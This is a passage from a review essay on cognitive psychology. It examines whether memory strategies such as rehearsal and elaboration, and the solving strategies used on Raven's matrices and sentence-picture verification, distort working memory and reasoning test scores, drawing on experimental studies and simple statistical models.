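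People rehearsed more and recalled more when Tan and Ward presented lists more slowly. This does not show that the extra rehearsal improved recall, because people could have spent some of the added time forming mental images or sentences.

In three of their four experiments in 2018, Souza and Oberauer had participants either rehearse aloud as they wished or follow an instruction to rehearse cumulatively. The instruction lengthened people's cumulative rehearsals by about one word, but their recall stayed the same or got worse. In one of these experiments, the researchers also tested fixed rehearsal, which lowered recall substantially.

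Participants who rehearsed freely might already have been rehearsing as much as was useful, so more rehearsal would not have helped them. So, in a final experiment, Souza and Oberauer gave each participant the rehearsals that someone else had freely produced in an earlier experiment. In the comparison condition, participants said "babibu" wherever the other person had rehearsed a word. Recall was no better with the words than with "babibu".

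Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2015) had already used computer simulations to explain why rehearsal might help so little. A person who rehearses a list has to retrieve it first, and if she retrieves two words in the wrong order, she practises the mistake. She also rehearses the early words more often than the later ones. Saying "phone" six times and "river" once strengthens "phone" so much that it may interfere with recall of later words. In the simulations, rehearsal improved recall at the start of the list but worsened it further on. Atkinson and Shiffrin left both problems out of their calculation because they assumed that every rehearsal restores the right item.

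Souza and Oberauer (2020), in *No Evidence That Articulatory Rehearsal Improves Complex Span Performance*, extended the experiments to lists with a second task. In the first experiment, 80 students remembered lists of six German nouns. Half of the students had blank gaps between the words. The other half used the gaps to judge whether a line would fit between two squares, which left them free to speak. The students with the second task rehearsed less than those with blank gaps. In both groups, students who rehearsed more cumulatively also recalled more. In a second experiment, Souza and Oberauer trained one group in cumulative rehearsal. This group rehearsed much more than a control group but recalled no more.

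Participants in these experiments rehearsed aloud. People may rehearse faster in silence, so the experiments could have missed a benefit. Tan and Ward had compared silent and spoken rehearsal and found equal recall, and Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019) report that further experiments found the same, including with distraction between the words. This answers the worry that speaking aloud harms memory, but it doesn't quite prove that the two kinds of rehearsal work in the same way, because recall would also be equal if neither had any effect.

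Borrowed schedules may also make rehearsal less useful. People who rehearse freely can repeat a word when they feel they are about to forget it, whereas someone else's schedule may have them repeat a word they already know well. The experiment shows that repeating the right words aloud is not enough to improve recall, but it doesn't show whether choosing when to repeat each word matters.

Some earlier experiments that told people to rehearse did find a benefit. Palmer and Ornstein (1971) found that cumulative rehearsal improved accuracy when they tested individual items, and Nishiyama and Ukita (2013) found that rehearsal helped people recall made-up words in any order. Souza and Oberauer accept these results but point out that span tasks require recall in the original order. In an experiment by Estes (1991) on memory for order, people who said a list of five consonants aloud once more before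 recalling it did worse than people who recalled it immediately. They did only slightly better than people who had spent the same time saying "la".

Researchers who think rehearsal improves recall also cite the drop in recall when people must say irrelevant syllables during a list. Souza and Oberauer reply that the syllables interfere with the words as well as preventing rehearsal. In several studies, saying the syllables for longer increased forgetting only when the syllables varied, which fits interference better than the idea that words fade without rehearsal.

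These experiments make it doubtful that rehearsing more raises span scores. They don't show that every form of repetition is useless, and the difference between repetition and mere reading in Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane's table still needs an explanation. If Souza and Oberauer are right, students repeated the lists they could still remember and reported only reading the ones they had forgotten. The amount a person rehearses would then partly reflect capacity, and adjusting span scores for rehearsal to remove the effect of strategy would also remove some of the effect of capacity.

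### Whether people keep to one strategy

Strategy can produce lasting differences between people's scores only if people tend to use the same strategy again. In Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane's experiment, the average rate of elaboration hardly changed from one week to the next, but that could have happened even if some people elaborated more and others less.

People change strategies between tasks. Morrison and colleagues (2016) gave university students seven working memory tasks and asked them multiple-choice questions about their strategies. Ritakallio and colleagues report that rehearsal and grouping were the most common answers in the six tasks that used words, but not in the seventh, in which participants had to identify a missing number. They also report that the mix of strategies differed significantly from task to task.

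In Ritakallio and colleagues' first experiment, the proportion of people who reported any strategy ranged from 44% to 74%. It was highest in the span tasks and lowest in tasks where people judged whether each item matched one shown a certain number of places earlier. People also used more elaborate strategies for letters than for colours, perhaps because letters are easier to group and turn into words. Hrysanidis and colleagues found that about half of the children reported some strategy in all five tasks, but rehearsal was the main strategy for 43% of them when they reversed spoken letters and for only 8% when they compared pictures with earlier ones.

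It is harder to tell whether people keep the same strategy when they repeat a task. The best-known evidence comes from the follow-up study by Logie and colleagues (1996), in which 43% of the volunteers did not reliably show all the effects of similar-sounding and long words. They measured each effect with both spoken and written words, and about a year later they retested 40 people, half of whom had lacked an effect the first time. Correlations between the sizes of the effects on the two occasions ranged from −.31 to .09, so a person's earlier result was almost no guide to the later one.

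If people show the effects when they rehearse words by sound, and lose them when they use images or meaning, these correlations suggest that they had changed strategies. But the effects are differences between two span scores, and differences are often unreliable even when the scores are not. For two scores with equal variances and equal reliabilities,

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

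where r is the reliability of each score and c is the correlation between them. With a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70, the result is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. Most of what the two scores have in common is the person's general level of recall, which the subtraction removes. The errors remain. A retest correlation for the difference would then be only about .33 even if nobody changed strategy.

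In *Interpreting potential markers of storage and rehearsal*, Wang, Logie and Jarrold (2016) reanalysed the data and also found that the size of each effect depended on how much the person could recall. On their fitted curve for spoken words, someone who can recall six dissimilar words recalls about 2.4 fewer when the words sound alike, whereas someone who can recall three recalls almost as many. The original test gave people only three lists of each length, so a small error could easily cancel or reverse an effect in someone with a low span. The missing effect would then reflect low recall and imprecise measurement, and would not be evidence that the person had used an unusual strategy.

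Wang and colleagues also found some consistency in the effects in the original data. People who lost more from similar-sounding words when they heard them tended to lose more when they read them, with a correlation of .28. For word length the correlation was .44. This consistency makes the retest correlations of about zero more suggestive of a change of strategy. However, 40 people are too few to settle the question, because an observed correlation of .09 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −.2 and .4.

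The original study provides more direct evidence that strategy influences the effects. People's reported strategies helped explain the size of their effects even after Logie and colleagues accounted for their spans. Some people said they rehearsed the words silently, while others said they used visual images or remembered only first letters. Logie argues that researchers who average across such people and treat their differences as noise may reach the wrong conclusions about how memory works.

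Della Sala and colleagues (1991) studied a man who consistently did not show the standard effects. His digit span was 9, well above the usual 7, so a low span could not easily explain their absence, and neither could a single unlucky test. When they told him to rehearse the items silently, the effects appeared. Evidently he had been able to rehearse all along but habitually did something else.

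## Whether strategy is a contaminant, an effect of capacity or part of the ability

A sceptic about span tests could assemble the findings so far into an argument:

1. Scores on a span test vary with strategy.
2. People differ consistently in the strategies they use.
3. Strategy is not part of the construct.
4. Strategy does not depend on capacity.
5. Therefore, a consistent difference between two people's scores need not be a difference in capacity.

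The conclusion is modest, since most differences in score could still reflect capacity. It would also hold if capacity only partly determined strategy, because two people with equal capacities could still use different strategies and get different scores. So the dispute is mostly about how much of the variation in scores the argument applies to, and whether "contamination" is the right word for it.

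Few psychologists deny that scores vary with strategy, but one can object that the variation is too small to matter. Among the 148 students who took operation span and reading span tests, reported elaboration accounted for only about 8% of the variance in scores. The figure may be lower still for simple span. In *Contribution of strategy use to performance on complex and simple span tasks* (2010), Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane gave 105 students two complex and two simple span tasks. Reported elaboration correlated .35 and .31 with the complex span scores, but only .15 and .13 with the simple span scores.

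Turner and Engle had argued the opposite in 1989. They claimed that strategies distort simple span, and that the sums or sentences in complex span largely prevent their use. Bailey and colleagues explain their result by supposing that people can keep about four items in mind at once, and that imagery and similar strategies mainly help them recover items that have dropped out. By the end of a simple list of eight words, about four have dropped out. In a complex list of five, each new sentence or sum pushes out the word before it, so four of the five have dropped out. These strategies can therefore help with 80% of the complex list but only half of the simple one. If this is right, the sceptic can answer that strategy matters most in the tests psychologists designed to limit it.

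Consistency is harder to establish. In the same research, the share of lists on which a student reported elaborating had a reliability of .90 to .97 within a single task, but a choice made once at the start of the task would also produce reliability that high. In *Does Differential Strategy Use Account for Age-Related Deficits in Working-Memory Performance?*, Bailey, Dunlosky and Hertzog found that the shares correlated .72 across two tasks in one session, operation span and reading span. The best evidence of lasting habits comes from Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, in which 152 students did their span tasks in weekly sessions. Elaboration in operation span correlated .48 with elaboration in reading span a week later, and the other correlations between tasks in different weeks ranged from .21 to .47.

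These students had habits, but not rigid ones. If a person's reports combine a lasting tendency with a choice made that day, a correlation of .48 means that about half of the variation lasted the week. The correlation may understate the habit, because the tasks differed as well as the dates. People who elaborated in span tasks were hardly more likely to do so when learning pairs of words (the correlations were below .18), which counts against a general trait of being strategic. But the sceptic's argument only requires people to be consistent on the test whose scores are in question.

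The other two premises, that strategy is not part of the ability being measured and that it does not depend on capacity, are more disputed. One way to test them is to examine what strategy contributes to the predictions that make span tests useful.

### Strategy and what span predicts

Span scores predict how well people read, reason and learn. If strategy only contaminates the scores, it should weaken these predictions. Strategy might instead be the reason the scores are predictive, if people who use good strategies in a span test also use good strategies elsewhere.

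Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane proposed a more limited role for strategy. Their *strategy affordance hypothesis* holds that strategy explains a correlation between span and another test only where both tasks afford the same strategies. A task affords a strategy if people can use that strategy to do it. For example, picturing a doctor with a lobster can help someone remember those words in a span task or learn the pair "doctor–lobster", but the technique is little use for answering questions about a passage of prose.

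To test this, they gave their 148 students two memory tests and two reading comprehension tests as well as the span tasks. One memory test was the set of 40 word pairs, and the other was a list of 20 words to recall in any order. Each comprehension test had eight passages followed by questions. The students' reports fitted the idea that the tasks call for different strategies. They reported forming images for 31% of the word pairs and sentences for 20%. In the comprehension tests they reported skimming, reading the questions first or summarising the main ideas, and fewer than 1% mentioned any of the usual span strategies.

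The researchers combined the scores of each kind into one measure and used regressions to estimate how much of the variance in memory and comprehension span accounted for, first alone and then after reported elaboration. Span alone accounted for 20% of the variance in memory, but it added only 12% when they entered elaboration first. Strategy therefore accounted for 8 of the 20 percentage points, or 40% of the relationship. For comprehension, span accounted for 14% alone and 13% after strategy, so strategy accounted for about 7% of the relationship.

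The correlations show where the difference comes from. The variance that span adds after strategy is

added variance = (a − b × c)² / (1 − c²)

where a is the correlation between span and the other test, b is the correlation between strategy and that test, and c is the correlation between span and strategy, which was .28. This gives

memory: (.44 − .38 × .28)² / (1 − .28²) = .12

comprehension: (.38 − .11 × .28)² / (1 − .28²) = .13

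Span had similar correlations with memory (.44) and comprehension (.38). Students who elaborated more in the span tasks did better on the memory tests (a correlation of .38) but hardly any better on the comprehension tests (.11). Strategy accounted for 35% to 44% of span's relationship with each individual memory test, and for 0% to 12% of its relationship with each individual comprehension test.

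The 40% includes everything strategy shares with span, because strategy was entered first. If larger capacities lead people to elaborate, some of that shared portion is due to capacity. But strategy still accounted for another 7% of the variance in memory when span was entered first, so it was not merely a proxy for span. Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane also acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could underlie all of these correlations. For example, a student who is willing to take trouble over a dull task might both form images and score well.

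Psychologists who take the correlation between span and word learning as evidence that learning depends on capacity are probably overestimating capacity's role, because part of that correlation comes from people using elaboration on both tasks. But elaboration can explain almost none of the correlation between span and comprehension.

It does no better with *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on specific knowledge. Bailey and colleagues thought strategy might matter here because some methods work better than others on these tests too, and people who look for a good method in one task might do the same in another. In one test, students saw five groups of four letters and had to find the group that broke a rule the others followed. In another, they worked out a rule for the position of an X in rows of dashes. The second experiment added Raven's matrices,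 in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern.

In the first experiment, complex span accounted for 17% of the variance in fluid intelligence both before and after the researchers controlled for strategy. In the second, the figure rose from 9% to 11%. For the longer lists in simple span, it rose from 14% to 16%. Neither rise was statistically significant, but both were in the direction expected if strategy were a contaminant, and Turley-Ames and Whitfield had found a significant rise with reading comprehension. Students who elaborated more did somewhat better on Raven's matrices, with correlations of .19 to .33 depending on the span task, but the correlations with the other two tests of fluid intelligence were close to zero. The link between span and fluid intelligence was weaker than usual in this sample, so there was less shared variance for strategy to explain.

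*Sources of individual differences in working memory* (Cokely, Kelley and Gilchrist, 2006) separated two things that high-span people do differently. The experiment used part-list cuing, a form of interference in which people who see some of a list again as a reminder usually recall fewer of the remaining words. If high-span people are better at shutting out distractions, as many psychologists believe, the reminders should disrupt them less.

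Reminders disrupted recall more in high-span students than in low-span students. Forty students studied lists of 16 words, and for half the lists they saw eight of the words again as reminders when recalling the rest. The quarter of students with the lowest spans recalled 36% without reminders and 35% with them. The quarter with the highest spans fell from 50% to 37%. Some high-span students said they had tried not to look at the reminders, so in a second experiment, with 64 students, Cokely and colleagues made everyone judge whether each reminder came from the beginning, middle or end of the list. The top quarter then fell from 45% to 28%, while the bottom quarter stayed at 31%.

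The researchers suspected that high-span students had linked the words together while studying, and that reminders in a random order broke those links. They therefore taught all the students to join the words into a story, and had them tell it aloud to make sure they did. The reminders then lowered recall regardless of span. Evidently, low-span students could have used such a strategy from the start, and had seemed resistant to interference because they hadn't used one.

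High-span students still remembered more. On lists without reminders, span correlated .47 with recall in the first experiment, .42 in the second and .34 when everyone told stories. With only 64 students, the drop from .42 to .34 could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that strategy explained any of this advantage. Cokely and colleagues suggest that high-span people may be better at making up stories, know more words or search their memories more effectively. People learn words and how to make up stories, so the differences that remain when everyone uses the same strategy may not be differences in capacity.

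### Strategy as cause and as effect

People who elaborate more tend to have higher spans, and Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane described two explanations. On the *strategy-as-cause* hypothesis, people score higher simply because they use better strategies. On the *strategy-as-effect* hypothesis, people with larger capacities have enough left during the task to form an image or a sentence, which raises their scores further. The sceptic's argument assumes something like the first hypothesis, since it treats strategy as independent of capacity.

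Some evidence supports the view that strategy is an effect of capacity. Imbo, Duverne and Lemaire (2007) found that people doing mental arithmetic chose a simple strategy more often when they had less working memory to spare, particularly on the hardest problems. In *Individuals use encoding strategies tailored to their abilities*, Lin and Leber (2026) studied what people choose to remember when a display contains more than they can hold, and concluded that people make choices that suit their ability.

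Schelble, Therriault and Miller (2011), in *Classifying retrieval strategies as a function of working memory*, tested the idea by asking people to name as many animals as they could in five minutes. Participants might go through the alphabet, picture a jungle, or use biological groups such as kinds of dog. Naming by groups worked best. Among 124 students, those with higher reading spans used this strategy slightly more often (a correlation of .22) and named more animals. Reading span explained 5% of the variance in the number of animals named, but only 2% after allowing for this one strategy.

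In a second sample, 88 students named animals while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever three odd digits came in a row. The high-span students lost their advantage, and span no longer predicted who would name animals by groups. Schelble and colleagues interpret this as a sign that spare capacity helps people adopt the good strategy, and that the digit task had used up that capacity.

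Their data support this only weakly. The correlation between span and use of the strategy was .12 under the digit load and .22 without it, and samples of this size cannot distinguish the two. Among the quarter of students with the highest spans, use of the strategy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, although it should have been lower under load if the digits had kept these students from using it. Participants also reported their strategies only after they had finished, so nobody knows which animals came from which strategy. The experiment shows that the strategy helped as much with the load as without the load, including for people with low spans.

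Older adults usually have lower spans, so if low capacity made people give up on elaboration, older adults should elaborate less. Bailey, Dunlosky and Hertzog expected this, and set out to measure how much of the age difference in span it explained. In their first experiment, 27 students (average age 19) recalled 53% of the words in reading span, and 25 older adults (average age 69) recalled 40%. But the older group reported elaborating on 34% of lists, and the younger group on 27%. In a second experiment, the two groups' rates were almost equal for both reading span (34% and 36%) and operation span (28% and 29%).

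Strategy therefore explained almost none of the variance associated with age. In the second experiment, age accounted for 15% of the variance in reading span, and for 14% after the researchers controlled for elaboration. For operation span, it accounted for 11% both before and after. Speed explained much more. Controlling for scores on two quick tests, in which participants compared strings of letters or patterns, reduced the variance associated with age by 59% to 74%.

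This case is awkward for the sceptic because a large and repeatable difference in scores did not come from the strategies people chose. It is also awkward for the strategy-as-effect hypothesis, because whatever lowered the older adults' scores did not lower their rate of elaboration, although within each group people who elaborated more had higher spans (correlations between .23 and .60). However, rates of use are a coarse measure. Older adults could have formed images more slowly, or formed poorer ones, and the speed tests might have detected this. But elaborating improved their recall at least as much as it improved the students'. The samples were small, and the older adults had three or four more years of education, which may have taught some of them useful techniques.

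Experiments that tell people which strategy to use should give clearer answers. In *Working memory capacity, strategic allocation of study time, and value-directed remembering*, Robison and Unsworth (2017) showed participants 30 boxes, numbered 1 to 30, each hiding a word. Participants had two minutes to click on boxes and study the words, which was enough time to look at every word but not to learn them all. For each word they then recalled, they scored the number of points shown on its box.

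In the first experiment, 122 students studied as they pleased. Those with higher scores on three complex span tasks earned more points (a correlation of .41). The most successful approach was to ignore the low-value words completely. High-span students were more likely to try this at least once, but how often students used it was only weakly and non-significantly correlated with span (.14). On lists where students did use it, span and points were almost uncorrelated (.06), compared with a correlation of .35 on other lists.

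In the second experiment, Robison and Unsworth told 200 students about the strategy, half before the first of six lists and half after the third. The table gives the correlation between span and points.

| When students learned the strategy | Lists 1 to 3 | Lists 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first list | .10 (told to use it) | .07 (free to choose) |
| After the third list | .44 (free to choose) | .46 (told to use it) |

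Students who heard the strategy at the start performed about equally well whatever their span. Robison and Unsworth take this as evidence that high-span people usually do better largely because they develop and carry out better strategies. The bottom row makes this conclusion less secure. If low-span students had lacked only the right strategy, giving it to them halfway through should have closed the gap, but the correlation did not fall at all. They may have settled into a way of studying that they found hard to abandon. Yet they earned more points after the instruction, and across the experiment it helped low-span and high-span students equally.

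In the first experiment, ignoring low-value words correlated .14 with span and .29 with points. If high-span students did better only because they chose this strategy more often, span should have correlated about .14 × .29, or .04, with points. The actual correlation was .41, so differences in who chose the strategy cannot explain much of the advantage. The strategy may instead have changed how much capacity mattered, because ignoring the low-value words leaves a smaller task that more people can do well.

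All these studies use span test scores as their measure of working memory capacity, and the sceptic distrusts those scores. A correlation between span and the use of a good strategy might arise because capacity allows the strategy, or because people who use good strategies in a span test also use good strategies in the next task. Interventions such as the digit stream avoid part of this problem because the experimenter directly reduces everyone's available capacity. The arithmetic experiment is therefore better evidence than any of the correlations that strategy is an effect of capacity.

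### Memory skill as part of working memory

Both hypotheses treat capacity and strategy as separate. Ericsson and Kintsch questioned this separation in 1995 with their theory of *long-term working memory*. They started from the fact that skilled people can draw on more information than a store of about seven chunks could hold. A reader has to keep earlier parts of a text available to understand the next sentence, and a chess master can draw on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, according to an estimate cited in Hambrick's (1998) summary of the theory.

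On their account, skilled people store information in long-term memory as they work, in ways that let them retrieve it quickly. One way is to fit new material into patterns they already know. Another is to build a *retrieval structure*, a set of cues arranged in advance so that each cue leads to one piece of the material. The student who remembered digits as running times did both. Delaney (2018) describes such experts as rebuilding the structure at recall and using its cues, together with the meaning they gave the digits, to find each group. Their performance suggested that long-term memory, which had seemed too slow and unreliable for this kind of work, is unreliable mainly when a person has no cue that picks out the right memory.

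Chase and Ericsson had already proposed that working memory expands as skill increases, citing the digit expert as well as a mental calculator and a waiter who used memory techniques. If so, the digit expert's span of 79 accurately reflected his working memory for digits, which had grown. Strategy would then be part of the construct, at least for skilled people, and it would make no sense to subtract it from the score.

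A defender of the sceptic's premise can accept all of this but reply that it concerns a different construct. Psychologists use operation span to estimate a general limit that affects reading and reasoning as well as lists of words. The digit expert's skill did not carry over to letters, so it is not general. Ericsson and Kintsch likewise argue that people acquire long-term working memory in one domain at a time. So an employer hiring a waiter should count the waiter's memory techniques as part of the ability, but a psychologist studying how a general limit affects reading should not.

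This division is less clear for reading. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat reading comprehension as a form of expert performance, which most educated adults have practised for years. Reading span might then predict comprehension partly because both depend on reading skill. The results from the 148 students partly fit this explanation. Reading span correlated .41 and .32 with the two comprehension tests, while operation span, which uses sums instead of sentences, correlated .25 and .21. But skill at reading sentences probably doesn't explain why operation span also predicted comprehension.

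It is also uncertain how much of the theory applies to an ordinary span test. A student who quickly makes a sentence out of "eagle" and "candle" uses ordinary language, not a structure that took hundreds of hours to build. Delaney reviews the theory and a rival, template theory, and finds shortcomings in both.

Strategy might also belong to the construct if complex span measures control of attention, as many psychologists think. Control of attention is the ability to keep hold of a goal when other things compete for it, and a person who keeps building a story while checking sums is doing that. Cokely and colleagues suggest that differences in attentional control partly reflect how people use their resources, not only the amount they have. But their own training results limit this argument, because an example and a three-word practice were enough to remove the relationship between span and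 interference. If control of attention is a lasting ability, it should not be so easy to equalise.

### When strategy and capacity rise together

The model X = C + S + E assumed that capacity and strategy were independent. Suppose that they correlate at r instead, with the variances still 0.5 for capacity, 0.3 for strategy and 0.2 for error. The covariance of capacity and strategy is r × √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.387r. It adds to the variance of the score twice:

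variance of X = 1 + 0.775r

correlation with capacity = (0.5 + 0.387r) / (√0.5 × √(1 + 0.775r))

When r is 0, this gives the original 0.71. When r is 0.5, it gives 0.694 / (0.707 × 1.178), or 0.83. When r is 0.8, it gives 0.810 / (0.707 × 1.273), or 0.90. The correlation is still 0.85 if everyone uses the same strategy, so once r exceeds about 0.55, the score is a better indicator of capacity when people choose their own strategies than when a researcher makes them all use one.

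This happens because people with more capacity also tend to use better strategies, which widens the gaps between scores. When r is 0.8, a person with one extra unit of capacity gains another 0.62 units, on average, from better strategies, so the gap in score is 1.62 units. The error is no larger than before, which makes it smaller relative to the gap. A large effect of strategy on scores is therefore not enough to show that strategy makes them worse measures of capacity.

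The table also includes the results of controlling for strategy in a regression, as Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane did. The last two rows assume, as before, that comprehension correlates 0.60 with capacity and is related to strategy only through capacity.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with capacity when people choose their own strategies | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with capacity when everyone uses the same strategy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
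| Correlation with capacity after statistical control for strategy | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Variance in comprehension that the score explains alone | 18% | 25% | 29% |
| Variance in comprehension that the score adds after strategy | 26% | 18% | 6% |

Controlling for strategy statistically has the same effect as having everyone use the same strategy only if capacity and strategy are independent. When they correlate, the regression removes all the variation in scores that strategy can predict, including much of the variation that comes from capacity. If capacity and strategy correlate at r = 0.8, what remains of the score correlates only 0.41 with capacity. A researcher who overlooks this might conclude that capacity has little to do with comprehension.

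The bottom rows suggest a way to estimate r from real data. If strategy depends heavily on capacity, controlling for strategy should sharply reduce the variance that span explains, even for tests on which the strategy is useless. In the real data, that variance fell only from 14% to 13% for comprehension, and in the two experiments on fluid intelligence it stayed at 17% in one and rose from 9% to 11% in the other. These results resemble the column for independent capacity and strategy more than the other two. The changes are smaller than in the model, probably because reported elaboration accounts for much less of the score than the model's 30%.

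The correlation of .11 between elaboration and comprehension gives a rough upper limit for r. On the table's assumptions, it equals r multiplied by the correlation between capacity and comprehension. Capacity must correlate at least .38 with comprehension, because the span score does and is an imperfect measure of capacity. So r would be at most .11 / .38, or about .29. In the model, the score would then correlate 0.78 with capacity, and making everyone use the same strategy would still raise that correlation.

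That estimate is very uncertain. With 148 students, an observed correlation of .11 means the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about .27, which would put r as high as .70. Counts of reported strategies also don't measure how well people carried them out, and a large capacity may matter more for carrying out a strategy than for choosing it. Finally, the model only adds strategy to capacity, but in Robison and Unsworth's task, ignoring the low-value words seemed to make capacity matter less.

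The value of r probably also differs between strategies. Most of the evidence suggests that elaboration depends weakly on capacity. Rehearsal may depend on it strongly, if Souza and Oberauer are right that people rehearse more because they have forgotten less. If a researcher controlled for both strategies in the same regression, the control for elaboration could remove contamination while the control for rehearsal removed capacity.

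The value of r also varies between groups. Among students left to find their own methods, a good strategy may be a sign of a large capacity. If one teacher then shows a class how to group digits and another teacher does not, the difference between the two classes' scores reflects the lesson, even if strategy and capacity were closely related beforehand.

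## Reasoning, spatial and attention tests that can be solved in more than one way

Psychologists who study whether memory span predicts reasoning often measure reasoning with Raven's matrices, which people also solve in more than one way. People use different strategies on tests of sentence comprehension, attention and reading too. Elaboration is only weakly linked to memory capacity, but the link between strategy and ability may differ on other tests, so researchers have to measure it for each kind of test.

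### Two ways to solve a matrix

The advanced version of Raven's matrices has 36 items of increasing difficulty. Each shows a three-by-three grid of geometric patterns with the bottom right one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing pattern from eight options. An easy item might look like this:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| one square | two triangles | three circles |
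| one triangle | two circles | ? |

The options are three squares, three circles, three triangles, two squares, two triangles, one square, one circle and four squares.

In *constructive matching*, the test-taker works out the answer before looking at the options. Suppose each row of a puzzle has one cell of triangles, one of circles and one of squares, in any order, and the number of shapes rises from one to three across the row. If the last cell of the bottom row is missing and the other two contain triangles and circles, the missing cell must contain three squares. The test-taker then looks for three squares among the options.

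In *response elimination*, she starts with the answer options and rules out those that don't fit. The other patterns in the right-hand column have three shapes each, so she can rule out every option except three squares, three circles and three triangles. Circles and triangles already appear in that column, so she picks the squares. She gets the item right without noticing that each row contains every shape once.

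Elimination also helps people who work out only part of an item. Someone who noticed the number rule and then guessed among the remaining options would be right one time in three, compared with one in eight for a blind guess. If she could do this on every item, she would average 12 correct answers out of 36 without fully solving any of them.

Earlier research found that strategies in span tasks explained almost none of the link between span and fluid intelligence. Those strategies, such as forming mental pictures of the items, don't help people solve matrices. Gonthier and Thomassin (2015), in *Strategy use fully mediates the relationship between working memory capacity and performance*, instead examined the strategies people use to solve the matrices themselves.

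In Gonthier and Thomassin's first study, some university students solved Raven's matrices however they liked. Others were taught constructive matching and could not see the answer options for the first 15 seconds of each item. Working memory capacity correlated with Raven's scores in both groups, but less strongly among the students who were taught the method. In the second study, students received no instruction and reported their strategies afterwards. Once Gonthier and Thomassin accounted for these reports, working memory capacity no longer predicted Raven's scores.

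Turley-Ames and Whitfield found the reverse with span and reading, where controlling for strategy strengthened the correlation. The two results are compatible if people with larger working memories are more likely to construct answers on Raven's. Strategy then accounts for part of the correlation, so controlling for it makes the correlation smaller.

However, the reports from the second study do not show whether strategy affects reasoning scores or reasoning ability affects the choice of strategy. A person who cannot work out the rule cannot construct an answer and has to eliminate options instead. Elimination would then result from failed reasoning, much as forgetting a word may lead people to report that they only read it. In that case, adjusting scores for strategy would remove some of the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

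In *Intra-individual strategy shifts in Raven's matrices*, Gonthier and Roulin (2020) found that participants in two samples of 100 people turned to eliminating answer options as the items became harder. Only those with both a large working memory capacity and a high need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) kept constructing answers late in the test. The change in strategy predicted 78% of the variance in accuracy between items, which is different from the variance in scores between people. Harder items would also produce both more errors and more elimination even if the strategy made no difference.

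The teaching experiment avoids this problem, but students who learned constructive matching also had to spend 15 seconds on each item before they could answer, so the extra thinking time might have produced the effect. Wingert (2018) repeated the experiment in *A Mechanistic Account of the Relation between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* and made both groups wait 15 seconds. The control group saw the options during the wait. A second experiment was similar, except that students answered questions about their strategy after every item.

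| | Free choice of strategy | Taught to construct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: correlation between working memory and Raven's | .33 | .06 |
| Experiment 1: accuracy of the lowest-span quarter | 42% | 54% |
| Experiment 2: correlation between working memory and Raven's | .22 | .25 |
| Experiment 2: accuracy of the lowest-span quarter | 51% | 54% |

The first experiment, with 300 students, supports Gonthier and Thomassin, because instruction helped the students with low spans and nearly removed the correlation. The second experiment, with 257 students, does not support them. Wingert suggests that repeated questions about strategy may have led the control group to construct answers too. This could explain why low-span students in that group did well, but both correlations should then have fallen to about .06, and neither did. Chance is a simpler explanation. Across both experiments,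 the pooled correlations are about .27 with free choice and .13 with instruction. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to rule out chance.

Wingert also failed to reproduce the result based on students' reports. In the first experiment, reported strategy was unrelated to working memory, and many students agreed with statements describing both strategies. They answered the questions only once, about the test as a whole, so they may well have used both. Jastrzębski, Ciechanowska and Chuderski (2018), in *The strong link between fluid intelligence and working memory cannot be explained*, used several measures of working memory, reasoning and strategy in two large samples. The link between working memory and reasoning did not drop significantly when they accounted for strategy. They concluded that strategy correlates with reasoning mainly because both correlate with working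 memory. Unlike Gonthier and Thomassin's participants, theirs had a time limit, which might matter because constructing an answer takes time.

Gonthier and Thomassin's claim that strategy accounts for the whole relationship therefore looks too strong. More plausibly, strategy contributes to Raven's scores, and people are fairly consistent in the strategies they use. Raden and Jarosz, in *Working memory, strategy, and distraction on gF tasks*, tracked people's eyes as they solved Raven's matrices and a set of figure analogies. Participants' strategies were highly consistent across the two tests, whatever their working memory capacity.

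Some test developers have made it harder to solve matrices by eliminating wrong answers, for example by having people assemble the missing pattern from a kit of symbols. *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (2016) reports that matrix scores agree better with other measures of the same ability when elimination is prevented. This suggests that ordinary scores reflect elimination as well as reasoning.

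### One test, two abilities

People who use different strategies seem to draw on different abilities in *sentence–picture verification*, whereas in matrix tests they may still draw on much the same ability. In sentence–picture verification, the test-taker reads a sentence such as STAR IS ABOVE PLUS, presses a key, sees a picture of a star and a plus sign, and decides whether the sentence describes the picture correctly.

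Carpenter and Just had explained performance on this task with a verbal model, in which a person holds the sentence in memory as a proposition, turns the picture into another proposition, and compares the two part by part. If the picture shows a star above a plus sign, checking STAR IS ABOVE PLUS takes a baseline number of comparisons, *k*. PLUS IS NOT ABOVE STAR is also true of the picture, but checking it takes *k* + 5 comparisons because of the negative. People should therefore answer more slowly after negative sentences.

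A person could avoid the extra comparisons by picturing a star above a plus sign before seeing the real picture. Then she only has to compare two pictures, so the wording of the sentence no longer matters.

MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, gave the task to 70 students and timed the sentence and the picture separately. The verbal model accounted for 89% of the variation in the group's average times between types of sentence. But the correlations between the model and each student's times ranged from .998 to −.877. The model fitted 43 students well and 16 poorly, with 11 in between. Among the 16, negative sentences did not slow the response to the picture.

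The table compares these two groups. A negative correlation means that students with higher ability responded to the picture faster.

| | Fitted the verbal model | Did not fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the sentence | 1,652 ms | 2,579 ms |
| Average time on the picture | 1,210 ms | 651 ms |
| Picture time and verbal ability | −.52 | −.33 |
| Picture time and spatial ability | −.32 | −.68 |
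| Picture time and verbal ability, with spatial ability held constant | −.44 | −.05 |
| Picture time and spatial ability, with verbal ability held constant | .07 | −.64 |

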